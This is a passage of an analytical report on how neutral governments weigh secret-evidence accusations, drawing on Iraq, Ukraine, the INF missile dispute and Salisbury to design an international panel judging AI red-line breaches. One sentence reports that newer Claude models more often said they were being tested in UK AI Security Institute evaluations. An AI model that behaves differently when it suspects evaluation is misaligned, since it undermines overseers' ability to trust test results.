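According to the Iraq Inquiry, the widespread belief that the dossier had overstated the evidence left "a damaging legacy, including undermining trust and confidence in Government statements", particularly those based on intelligence that "cannot be independently verified". The Inquiry warned that governments might find it harder to win support for military action. Its committee was well informed, but it was giving a judgement and did not measure the effect.

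Public support for the war fell in both the United States and Britain. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who endorsed the decision to use force fell from about seven in ten in the spring of 2003 to under four in ten by 2008. In Britain, an average of 54 percent told YouGov during 2003 that the war was right, but only 27 percent did in 2013.

Those figures reflect more than the missing weapons, because the war also killed well over 100,000 Iraqis and went badly for years. Gallup asked specifically whether the Bush administration had deliberately misled Americans about the weapons. About three in ten Americans thought so in mid-2003, and just over half did by 2008.

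People's memories changed too. When YouGov asked Britons in 2015 what they had thought at the time of the invasion, only 37 percent remembered supporting it. People who now say they never believed the dossier may be misremembering, so surveys asking how Iraq affected people's trust are weak evidence.

### The Syria vote

The best-known test came in August 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Prime Minister David Cameron wanted Britain to join American strikes on the Syrian government. This time, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee said in a published letter that the committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. Cameron told MPs that nobody could be 100 percent certain of this. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272.

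Cameron himself told the House that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion, and many other speakers brought up 2003. The government lost the vote even though it had avoided several of the faults that Chilcot later criticised.

But the margin was so small that seven MPs could have reversed the result by switching sides, and several ministers missed the vote. The opposition Labour Party's own text, which demanded compelling evidence but did not rule out force, also failed. Most MPs therefore voted for at least one text that left room for military action. A better deal between the party leaders might have produced a majority despite memories of Iraq.

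Other votes also count against a simple explanation. In March 2011 the Commons backed military action in Libya by 557 to 13. That operation had the Security Council's approval, and Muammar Gaddafi was threatening his opponents in public, so MPs did not have to rely on secret sources. In December 2015 they approved air strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria by 397 to 223. Cameron had told them, on the JIC's authority, that about 70,000 moderate fighters were available on the ground. Several MPs ridiculed the figure and compared it to the dossier, but the motion passed easily because the case for the strikes didn't depend on that figure.

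In a CNN poll in September 2013, about eight in ten Americans thought the Syrian government had used chemical weapons on its own people, yet nearly six in ten opposed letting the president strike. Most of those who opposed the strikes must have accepted the accusation. If the Iraq case contributed to their reluctance, it did so more by making them wary of another war in the Middle East than by making them doubt the evidence.

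### Iran in 2025

The argument over Iran in June 2025 helps separate distrust of intelligence agencies from distrust of the governments they serve. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, saying Iran was close to a bomb, and the United States joined nine days later. In March, President Trump's director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that the agencies did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Trump said "I don't care what she said" when reporters reminded him of her testimony.

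Opponents of the US strikes on Iran often compared them to the invasion of Iraq, but they also cited the intelligence agencies in support. After the strikes, many of the same people trusted a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which suggested limited damage, more than Trump's claim that the sites had been "obliterated". The agency had let a known fabricator's reports circulate before the Iraq war, but this does not seem to have done much to reduce its credibility with people who liked its conclusion.

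Party loyalty mattered a great deal. In a CNN poll taken just after the American strikes, 56 percent of Americans disapproved, but more than eight in ten Republicans approved and almost nine in ten Democrats did not. None of them had seen the evidence, so its quality can hardly explain the split.

The UN inspectors had more success with a narrower claim. The day before Israel attacked Iran, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its obligations to account for nuclear material. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said soon afterwards that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Many governments accepted the finding but did not agree that it justified an attack.

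### What people came to distrust

Distrust of governments seeking war fits the evidence better than distrust of intelligence itself. Americans believed the accusation against Syria but opposed the strikes, and critics of the attack on Iran cited intelligence against the president. None of this isolates the effect of Iraq, because no pollster asked matched groups about the same secret claim with and without a call for war.

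Distrust of particular governments matters too, though Iraq can't be its only cause. In Chaudoin and Lim's survey, Indians trusted the United States far more than Turks did, even though people in both countries could watch the search for Iraq's weapons fail. But Turkey borders Iraq and had to live with the war's consequences, so the same failure may have damaged trust far more there.

This is mildly encouraging for AI. A government that accuses a rival of crossing a red line will usually be asking for sanctions or a ban on a model, and people who would refuse to join a war may agree to that. But their agreement can't be counted on. In early 2022, several European governments doubted American warnings about Ukraine even though nobody was asking them to fight. The United States, which made the case against Iraq, is also the most likely accuser over AI, so a neutral state that remembers Powell's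 drawings has good reason to ask who else has checked the evidence.

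## Can a good track record stand in for the evidence?

A neutral state that can't see the evidence can still ask how often the body behind a finding has been right before. Most patients can't check a radiologist's reading of a scan either, and they accept it partly because radiologists are usually right. A government might reasonably accept an AI panel's finding for the same reason, but the panel's record would have to be very good.

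### From a record to a probability

Suppose an official in a neutral country thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the accused state crossed a red line. A panel then announces a breach and withholds its evidence. Chaudoin and Lim's formula used a single number for how often an accuser is right. Here it helps to use two, because a panel that catches nearly every guilty state may also condemn many innocent ones. Say the panel finds a breach in 90 percent of the cases where the state is guilty and in 10 percent of the cases where it is innocent. The 10 percent is its false-alarm rate. The official's new estimate of guilt is

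(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79 percent.

If the official thinks the false-alarm rate is 40 percent, perhaps because a rival government made the finding, the estimate rises only to 0.27 / 0.55, or about 49 percent. Sanctions would be hard to defend at that probability, though a government could defend them at 79 percent.

False alarms matter more here than missed breaches. If the panel with the 40 percent false-alarm rate caught every guilty state, its findings would raise the official's confidence that a state is guilty to 52 percent instead of 49. If the better panel halved its false-alarm rate to 5 percent, its findings would raise that confidence to about 86 percent, even if it then caught only 70 percent of guilty states. A panel that wants people to believe its findings should therefore let some doubtful cases go.

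Even the better panel would not convince everyone. An ally of the accused who started at 5 percent would end at 32.

### The cost of one error

The official has to get these figures from somewhere, and the obvious place is the panel's past findings. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for short records, now called the rule of succession. It estimates the chance that the next finding will be wrong as

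(errors + 1) / (findings + 2),

counting only findings whose truth has come out. The added numbers keep a short record from looking perfect. A body with one finding, which was correct, gets an estimate of one in three instead of zero.

A new body starts with an estimated chance of error of one in two. It needs eight correct findings in a row to bring that down to one in ten. If its first finding was wrong, it needs 17 more correct ones, and each further error adds nine to that number. A panel that issued one finding a year would need eight years to reach one in ten with a perfect record, or 18 if it began with a mistake, even if the truth about each finding always came out promptly.

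Eight correct findings are still weak evidence that the body is reliable. The rule assumes that every possible error rate is equally likely before the body has made any findings. On that assumption, after eight correct findings there is a 13 percent chance that more than a fifth of the body's findings will be wrong in the long run.

The one in ten in this calculation is the share of the panel's findings that are wrong. The 10 percent false-alarm rate is a different quantity, the share of innocent states that the panel condemns. Suppose 100 cases come before a panel and the accused state is guilty in 30 of them.

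| False-alarm rate | Guilty states found in breach | Innocent states found in breach | Share of findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| 40% | 27 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 28 of 55 (51%) |

This panel would need a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent for only one in ten of its findings to be wrong. The share of wrong findings also depends on which cases the panel hears. If 70 of the 100 states were guilty, a panel with a 10 percent false-alarm rate would be wrong in only 3 of its 66 findings. A panel could therefore improve its record without judging any better, by taking only cases in which the accuser already had strong proof. Outsiders also need to know how many innocent states the panel cleared to work out its false-alarm rate, so the panel would have to publish the cases it dismissed.

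### The warnings about Ukraine

The American and British governments warned for months that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. They showed the public only part of their evidence, and they were right. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes how advisers briefed President Biden in mid-October 2021, using intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. At the G20 summit in Rome two weeks later, Biden shared some details with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible.

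The public warnings became more specific. On 3 February 2022 Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, said Russia was planning to fake Ukrainian attacks as a pretext for invading. One option was a video with staged explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence. Axios' *AP reporter confronts Biden spokesperson over Russia allegations* (2022) called the exchange heated. In the State Department's transcript (2022), Price says he has just delivered the declassified information and offers Lee a printout of his statement. "That's you saying it," Lee replied. He said he remembered the claims about weapons in Iraq and the assurances that Kabul would not fall. The Taliban had taken Kabul six months earlier.

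Price was asking Lee to rely on the government's reputation. He said officials declassified intelligence only when they were confident in it, and pointed out that they had announced a similar Russian plot a few weeks before. But they had shown no evidence for that claim either, so it could not count as a success.

Lee also judged the government by its record, but he picked different examples. A government makes thousands of statements, and people can disagree about which ones belong in its record. Under the rule of succession, someone who counted only Iraq as an error and only the invasion of Ukraine as a success would put the chance of another error at one in two, the same as for a body with no record.

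*Blinded by Bias* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) draws on 44 interviews with senior officials to explain why so many European governments doubted the warnings. Of the 22 NATO members it classifies, 12, including France, Germany and Italy, did not think a full-scale invasion likely until very late. French and German officials brought up Iraq. A senior French officer said colleagues had suspected the Americans of lying about having more precise intelligence. The distrust extended to Britain, although its intelligence services had reformed thoroughly since 2003.

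The officials had other reasons for doubt besides Iraq, and these may have mattered more. French intelligence had seen the same Russian troops as the Americans but doubted that Putin would order an invasion that looked so harmful to Russia. A German official recalled people saying "he has to be crazy to do it". Ukraine's authorities were also telling the French that they didn't expect a large-scale invasion. The officials were speaking after events had proved them wrong, and they may have found it easier to talk about an American mistake in 2003 than their own in 2022.

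Poland and the Baltic states knew about the Iraq error too, but they had long considered Russia a threat to their existence and thought an invasion likely. The formula would produce a similar split even if everyone trusted the United States equally. With a false-alarm rate of 40 percent, the warning would raise someone's estimate of the chance of an invasion from 60 percent to 77 percent, but would raise an estimate of 10 percent to only 20 percent.

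After Russia invaded on 24 February, the doubters changed course quickly. Three days later Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a break with Germany's old defence policy. The Dutch government, which the week before had offered Ukraine helmets, protective vests and 100 sniper rifles, went on to give far more. But by then these governments could see the war for themselves. Sweijs and colleagues show that the governments changed their minds about Russia, but not that they became readier to believe American claims they couldn't check.

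The Americans were not right about everything. Jones reports that Biden's advisers had expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within a few days. And the invasion didn't prove that Russia had planned the fake video.

Invasion forecasts are about the easiest claims for a body to build a track record on, because everyone can see whether the invasion happens. A breach finding concerns something that has already happened, often inside a laboratory or a military command, and there may never be a public event that confirms or refutes it.

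### Findings that nobody can check

Price told Lee that if Russia dropped its plan for the video, that would not mean the plan had never existed. "But then it's unprovable," Lee said. Both were right, because exposing a plot may stop it, and then nobody can find out whether the accusation was true. An AI panel would have the same trouble whenever an accused state withdrew a model after a finding, since the state might be guilty and hiding the breach, or innocent and trying to reassure customers.

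The findings that are settled in public may not be typical. Pfaff and Miller (2021), in *From a Whisper to a Shout*, complain that American intelligence agencies can't talk about their successes, so their failures seem to be mounting. Suppose a panel has made 20 findings, of which two were wrong. If the public learns of both errors but only six of the 18 correct findings, the rule of succession gives a 30 percent chance that the next finding is wrong. With the full record, the chance would be 14 percent.

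Pfaff and Miller both teach at the US government's National Intelligence University, and they are arguing for their own profession. Secrecy can also make a record look too good. Outside the Beltway's *Secrecy and Democracy* quotes Charlie Savage of The New York Times on the August 2021 US drone strike in Kabul. The military said it had stopped suicide bombers, and its most senior general called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after the newspaper's video investigation showed that the target was an innocent aid worker. Without that investigation, the strike might still count as a success. Journalists would find it much harder to investigate a secret test of an AI model.

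Vague wording also makes a record hard to check. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, reportedly told the director of the CIA that an invasion was "not going to happen". He was in Kyiv when it began. Eight months later he told parliament that his service had been warning that Putin would use force "if necessary" to achieve his political goals. That warning would have fitted almost any outcome. An AI panel that found a model "capable of contributing to weapons development" could defend its finding just as easily, whatever came out later.

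Even a record of accurate findings may be a poor guide to the next case. In the winter of 2021–22, American officials correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine but misjudged how its army would fare. A panel that judged chemistry transcripts well might have no particular skill at determining whether a human approved a missile launch. Records in AI may also go out of date quickly. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, newer Claude models said more often that they were being tested, so a method that worked on older models could give wrong results on newer ones.

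### Testing a new panel

A new AI panel would have no past findings, but it could build a track record by judging practice cases whose answers the organisers already know. Some forensic laboratories test their examiners this way. The cases could include real breaches, forged transcripts, models with their safeguards secretly removed, and conversations that contain only textbook chemistry.

Since the organisers would know which of the accused were innocent, they could measure the false-alarm rate directly. If the panel cleared all the innocent parties in 18 such cases, they could use the rule of succession to estimate its false-alarm rate at 5 percent. Running these tests might take months, while building a record from real findings would take many years.

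The panel would probably make fewer mistakes in practice cases than in real ones, because its members would know that no powerful government was waiting for the answer, and the organisers might not think of the tricks that a real accuser or developer would use. A neutral official should allow for this when judging the results. But if the panel failed even the practice cases, everyone would have a good reason to ignore it.

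Once the panel had decided some real cases, independent reviewers with access to the secret files could reopen a random sample each year, including dismissed cases, and publish how many decisions held up. Random selection would prevent the panel from choosing only its successes for review and reduce the distortion that Pfaff and Miller complain about. The review would not help where the secret file was misleading, unless the reviewers could get new evidence. Third parties would also have to trust the reviewers, though they might find it easier to agree on reviewers in advance than to argue about each finding.

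The panel could also promise to release its evidence later. On the day of the finding, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the transcript, which is a short code computed from the file. Any change to the text would change the code, so when the panel released the transcript, anyone could check that it was the same one.

Delay makes some secrets safer to release. A model's hidden instructions lose their value once the developer replaces the model, and an employee who copied a transcript may eventually move abroad. But a working method for making a nerve agent stays dangerous. Jones also warns that each declassified report shows an adversary who or what the United States has been spying on, which helps the adversary improve its security. Later release would do little for an innocent state that had already spent years under sanctions.

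### The accused's right to reply

A good track record does not protect the accused's right to reply. If one in ten of a panel's findings is wrong, the record can't show which of the condemned states are innocent. An innocent state may be able to show that the finding against it is wrong if it knows the gist of the allegation. In Kadi's case, the European judges asked for evidence that the UN committee was right about him, without considering how often it had been right about other people.

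Dropping the gist could also damage the panel's track record, because a panel that never heard the accused's objections would make more mistakes and discover fewer of them. Once the accused has had a proper chance to answer, a neutral government that still can't see the transcript could reasonably rely on a good track record to settle its remaining doubts.

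## Can governments be persuaded by evidence shown only in private?

Instead of relying on its track record, a panel or an accuser could show neutral governments the evidence in confidence. States have long done this when accusing each other of breaking arms treaties. Officials at a briefing can ask questions and compare the answers with their own governments' intelligence. The public and the accused may learn only that the briefing took place.

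### The disclosure dilemma

A government that has proof of another's violation often hesitates to use it. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson explain why in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). Exposing a violation may help to punish the offender or deter others (an "incrimination benefit"), but it may also reveal how the accuser found out, which helps the offender hide better next time (an "adaptation cost"). A government faces a "disclosure dilemma" only if it expects both.

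Those accused can adapt quickly once evidence against them is published. When Germany released drone photographs that pointed to mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian forces went back, destroyed the graves and scattered the evidence. The United States won a great deal of support in 1962 by publishing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, but an internal American memo warned the next year that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid".

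Company secrets create a similar problem. In a trade dispute with the European Union, South Korea refused to hand over its shipbuilders' cost data, saying that disclosure would help competitors. The EU could not tell whether the data was really sensitive, or whether it would have proved the EU's case.

An accuser could remove the sensitive details and publish the rest. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, because other governments know that the accuser has a stake in the outcome and need those details to check the claim. Beijing's replies on distillation emphasised the missing evidence. The accuser could instead brief a few friendly governments, but it usually also needs votes from governments it doesn't trust with raw intelligence. Carnegie and Carson suggest that Washington might show its files on a nuclear programme to Britain and Australia, and then need Ghana and Estonia to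 vote with it at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Their own solution is for governments to give their evidence to an international organisation that keeps it secret. The organisation's experts compare the evidence with what they know from other sources, then publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. If the organisation has inspectors, it can also use the evidence as a lead, as the European Commission did with its informant in the BPB case. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia came to play this role. American officials held back intelligence until the tribunal had rules to protect it, then shared material that helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

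Carnegie and Carson's data on 106 international organisations suggest that almost half have some procedure for keeping secrets. In their most direct test, reported in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they found that after the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

Their theory predicts the first result. The second is harder to interpret because the agency began accepting intelligence in the early 1990s, when the end of the Cold War was changing much else about nuclear politics. The number of suspected facilities could also fall because states had learned to hide them. Neither result shows whether governments that saw none of the intelligence believed the agency's conclusions, which an AI panel would most need to know.

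A vault also can't make anyone deposit evidence against a friend. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, this has led the agency to look harder at Iran than at Pakistan. War crimes prosecutors have had the same problem. David Crane, the first chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, had worked in American intelligence, but he told Ripley, for *Standards of Admissibility for U.S. Intelligence as Evidence in International Criminal Proceedings*, that "they still didn't give me any information", because it was not in the American interest. Even if all its findings were correct, an AI panel that depended on American deposits could end up finding only against America's rivals.

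Leaks are a further risk, though Carnegie and Carson found that they were rare. They argue that protections for shared secrets need not be perfect, as long as they reduce the risks of disclosure enough to make it worthwhile. One official told them that his organisation's members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. That may be tolerable for trade figures, but in an AI case the accused could well be a state capable of such hacking. And if the file contained a method for making a nerve agent, a single leak would be enough to do the damage.

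### Russia's 9M729 missile

The closest precedent for a breach finding comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed more than 2,600 of them. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. After that, if one side suspected the other of cheating, they could argue about it in a joint commission, but no independent adjudicator could decide who was right.

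In July 2014 the US State Department announced that Russia had violated the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) notes that the announcement gave no details of the missile and cited no evidence. American officials had noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008 and raised it with Russia several times in 2013.

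The United States told Russia more in private than it said in public. By 2018 it had given Russia the internal name of the launcher vehicle, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. These details were at least as precise as the gist that European judges require governments to give a terrorism suspect. Russia denied everything and asked for more. Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, said these requests were an attempt to learn how the United States had detected the missile. He may have been right, but an innocent state would also have asked for more.

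One public detail changed Russia's story. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford, a White House official, named the missile as the 9M729 on 29 November 2017. Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until then, and it still insisted that the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty. Russia already knew the name, so publishing it revealed little about American sources, but doing so ended at least one line of denial after years of private meetings.

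In a briefing that his office released on 30 November 2018, Coats gave what The Diplomat (2018) called the most detailed American description of the violation so far. The treaty let either side test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land, provided it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either test might have looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher.

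Coats's reasoning is easy to follow, but it depends on both launchers having fired the same missile, and he published no photographs or flight data to prove that. On 26 November, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov had said that the 9M729 was an upgrade of a permitted missile and had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range on 18 September 2017. Anyone without their own intelligence had to choose between the two governments' figures.

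On 4 December NATO foreign ministers sided with the United States. NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) said the allies "have concluded" that the missile violated the treaty, and strongly supported the American finding of a "material breach", a legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end a treaty.

According to press reports, Russian diplomats in Geneva offered on 15 January 2019 to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the forbidden range, if the United States showed that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and said Russia must destroy the missile. On 23 January Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile was slightly longer than an older, legal one because it carried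 a bigger warhead and guidance system.

No official from the United States or any other NATO country came to Russia's display. The Americans objected, correctly, that displaying a canister does not show how far a missile can fly. A test flight would not have proved much more, because Russia could have put in less fuel. A developer accused of deploying a dangerous model could likewise demonstrate a safer version. But by staying away, the allies passed up a chance to ask questions and let Russia say that nobody wanted to see its evidence.

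### What moved the allies

The United States had told its NATO allies about the missile by January 2014, but they did not endorse the charge without qualification until December 2018, almost five years later. In July 2018, their leaders still said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment" unless Russia gave a credible answer.

On 20 October President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. In late November the Dutch government told its parliament in a letter that intelligence now confirmed the violation and that the Netherlands could establish this independently. The Moscow Times (2018) noted that the Dutch ministers did not specify their intelligence. On 27 November, the day the Dutch parliament published the letter, Coats said he would brief NATO defence and intelligence officials in Brussels that week (Shephard Media, *US intel chief to brief NATO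 on US withdrawal from INF treaty*).

The Dutch letter is the best sign that evidence mattered. It cannot have been a response to Coats's briefing, which he had not yet given, and confirmation by a second intelligence service is stronger evidence than another government's review of American files. But the Dutch did not say whether they had started from American leads, so outsiders can't tell how independent their confirmation was.

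Trump's announcement probably had more to do with the timing. Before October, an ally that endorsed the finding risked helping to end a treaty that protected Europe. Once the United States had decided to leave, the allies could do little to save the treaty by staying cautious, and they had good reason to make sure Russia was blamed for its collapse. On the day of the NATO statement, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply before the United States suspended its obligations, a delay that Germany had pressed for. The private evidence may have convinced the allies well before then, but they did not say so plainly until it suited them politically.

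A government that alleges an AI red line was crossed should expect its allies to weigh the consequences of endorsing the finding. If those consequences are why they hesitate, showing them more of the transcript won't help.

### The Salisbury briefings

In 2018, Britain won its allies' support only about three weeks after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. On 4 March, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. A police officer also fell ill. Britain identified the poison as Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed, blamed the Russian state and expelled 23 Russian diplomats.

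Britain then showed different audiences different amounts of evidence. It gave senior ministers and officials in the EU and NATO a detailed scientific analysis of the poison and intelligence reports that Russia ran a state assassination programme, according to UNIAN's summary of a Financial Times report. Prime Minister Theresa May confirmed to reporters that she had shared intelligence with EU leaders before they agreed that Russian responsibility was the only "plausible explanation", the Jersey Evening Post reported.

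On 22 March, the British ambassador gave a slide presentation to a wider group of diplomats in Moscow. The UK government's *Novichok nerve agent use in Salisbury* (2018) confirms the date, and Euronews (2018) later published the presentation's contents. The first slide contained a timeline, a map and photographs of the victims, most of which had already appeared in newspapers. When Russia's foreign ministry publicised the briefing, the British Foreign Office thanked it for the extra attention.

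On 26 March the United States and many other countries announced they were expelling Russian officials. Sengupta (2018), in *Salisbury nerve agent attack*, counted 23 states and NATO, and called the British intelligence key to their decision. The Times of Israel's *Britain shared ‘unprecedented’ intelligence over spy attack* put the number of suspected spies expelled at nearly 150, including 23 by Britain, while The Cipher Brief gave a total of more than 150 from two dozen countries.

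British officials were the main source for the claim that the intelligence had been decisive, and they had an interest in saying so. But Mark Sedwill, Britain's national security adviser, told The Cipher Brief and other reporters that the expulsions were mainly a response to "a range of aggressive Russian behavior", of which Salisbury was the latest example. The United States also had its own reasons. In a background call published by the White House (2018), officials said the Russian consulate in Seattle was closed because it was near a submarine base and the aircraft maker Boeing.

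Austria, Greece and Portugal joined the EU statement blaming Russia but expelled nobody. Austria's government said it wanted to remain a bridge between East and West. So governments can agree on who is guilty after a briefing and still not impose even a minor penalty, such as expelling a few diplomats.

The allies also soon had independent confirmation of the chemistry. In April the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed the identity of the poison from samples its own inspectors had taken, but it did not identify who had used it. An AI panel could divide its work in the same way. Independent chemists could confirm that a transcript contains a working method, and the accuser would then need intelligence only to show that the accused state's model had written it.

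### A nuclear test that the monitors could not confirm

The United States had much less success when it accused China of a secret nuclear test. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling", a method of weakening the shock waves that monitors listen for, usually by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

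The CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, responded the same day. It said its sensors could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and had detected nothing on that date that looked like a nuclear test. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the country's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement to rebut the American charge.

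But the statement could not clear China, because DiNanno was alleging a muffled explosion, which might well fall below the threshold. On 17 February the United States released more details, which concerned a tiny tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, described it as a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nor, China's old test site. He said it did not fit an earthquake or mining, and that he was relying on additional data as well (quoted in National Herald, *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*).

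That day the CTBTO added that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. Both were far below the size at which it could identify a nuclear test, and it considered the data insufficient to support the allegation. The coordinates it gave for them are about 60 kilometres apart, though such faint signals are hard to locate precisely. Its two statements are consistent, but someone who read only the first could easily have thought that the sensors had detected nothing.

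Public evidence could neither confirm nor rule out the United States' accusation against China. The best way to check it would have been to send inspectors to the suspicious site. The test-ban treaty provides for such visits only once it is in force, and it isn't, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a Polish institute's analysis dated 17 February, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a Japanese analysis from March, still described the matter as uncertain, although Japan is an American ally with good reason to worry about Chinese weapons. Allies may have seen more evidence in private, but none had endorsed the accusation by mid-February.

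The evidence was weaker than in the Salisbury case, where there were victims and a poison that others could analyse. The United States' motives were also more open to suspicion. Trump had said in October 2025 that the country would resume nuclear testing on an equal basis with others, so proof of a Chinese test would have given him a justification for doing so. The United States was not asking its allies for anything specific, which made it easy for them to say nothing.

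AI tests will often have a detection threshold too. If a panel's chemists ask a model 200 questions and get no dangerous answers, the accused state will announce that the panel has cleared it. The panel would do better to report its result and what the test could have missed in the same sentence.

### States outside the briefing room

Little of this shows how private evidence affects non-aligned states, because accusers mostly brief their allies. In April 2018 Russia asked the OPCW's executive council to approve a joint Russian-British investigation of the Salisbury poisoning. Six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. Some of the 17 may have believed Britain but wanted to stay out of the dispute. Such private belief would not help an accuser that needed a majority for sanctions.

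Non-aligned governments have also objected in principle to the use of other countries' intelligence. Ripley describes how UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan tried to set up an office to analyse information for his senior officials after an earlier unit closed in 1999. Non-aligned states blocked it, arguing that using staff lent by governments gave rich countries an unfair advantage. They had some grounds for suspicion, since the earlier unit had relied partly on American intelligence, and the Americans appear to have misled UN peacekeeping officials about the number of refugees still in camps in Zaire.

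Russia and others have made similar complaints to the IAEA about findings that start from intelligence. In 2012 someone leaked the Associated Press a graph that supposedly showed Iranian work on a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, warned afterwards that the agency's credibility would suffer seriously if it did not vet such material rigorously. Having a separate body examine the evidence in confidence therefore solves only part of the problem for third parties. They no longer have to trust the accuser, but they have to trust the body's staff to notice when the accuser's evidence is misleading, and they cannot observe how the staff check it.

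An AI panel could reduce that difficulty by letting non-aligned countries help choose who reads the file. A chemist nominated by India or Brazil could report back that the transcript was convincing without revealing the method. The government would not have seen the evidence itself, but it would have the word of someone it chose, which a good reputation alone can't provide.

### When the accused refuses to accept a finding

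Russia did not accept the missile finding or the blame for Salisbury, and by March 2026 China had not accepted the charge that it had conducted a nuclear test. Publishing more evidence does not necessarily persuade the accused government. In September 2018 Britain released camera images of two suspects in the Salisbury case and the names on their passports. The two men then said on Russian television that they had come to see the cathedral.

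States do sometimes admit a breach. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviets said for years that the radar was for tracking satellites, but in October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation. The United States had had satellite photographs of the radar, which was enormous and could not be moved, since 1983. The leadership in Moscow had changed since then, and the new leaders wanted better relations with Washington and could blame their predecessors. Anthropic likewise had its own reasons to accept the UK AI Security Institute's criticism of Claude.

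Disclosure can also win partial cooperation. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and Syria bulldozed what was left. In April 2008 American officials told Congress and the press that it had been a nuclear reactor. The Washington Institute (2008) reported that Syria then let IAEA inspectors take samples at the site but refused them access to three others. Syria conceded nothing about the reactor, but the inspectors obtained their own evidence.

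A finding can still lead to penalties for a government that does not accept it. Britain chose its 23 expulsions to damage Russia's undeclared spy network, and expulsions by its allies extended the damage beyond Britain. Russia retaliated by expelling diplomats, including 60 Americans, according to Arab News' *Russia summons Western diplomats as spy rift deepens* (2018).

The missile finding kept NATO united but did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia had already fielded several battalions of the 9M729 and did not withdraw them. The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, and later that month the United States tested a ground-launched missile of a range the treaty had banned. Carnegie and Carson argue more generally in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a rule, because it shows how common cheating is and makes the cheater look more threatening. Enforcers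 who understand this publicise some violations and keep quiet about others.

An AI red line could be fragile in the same way. If a panel announced that one state had deployed a forbidden model and that state kept using it, its rivals might decide they needed one too. The panel could first approach that state in private and give it a few weeks to withdraw the model without admitting anything. This might end the danger sooner, but other states would not learn that anybody had enforced the red line.

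## Does publishing a dissent strengthen or weaken a finding?

The people who read a secret file on everyone else's behalf may disagree about what it proves. Suppose five of the seven panel members in the chemistry case find a breach and two do not. The panel could announce its conclusion without mentioning the vote, or it could publish the vote and the minority's reasons. Reporters and academics can read the evidence after an ordinary trial and criticise the verdict, but they can't do that here, and a special advocate who has seen the transcript may argue only in closed hearings. The two dissenters may be the only people who can tell outsiders what is wrong with the case.

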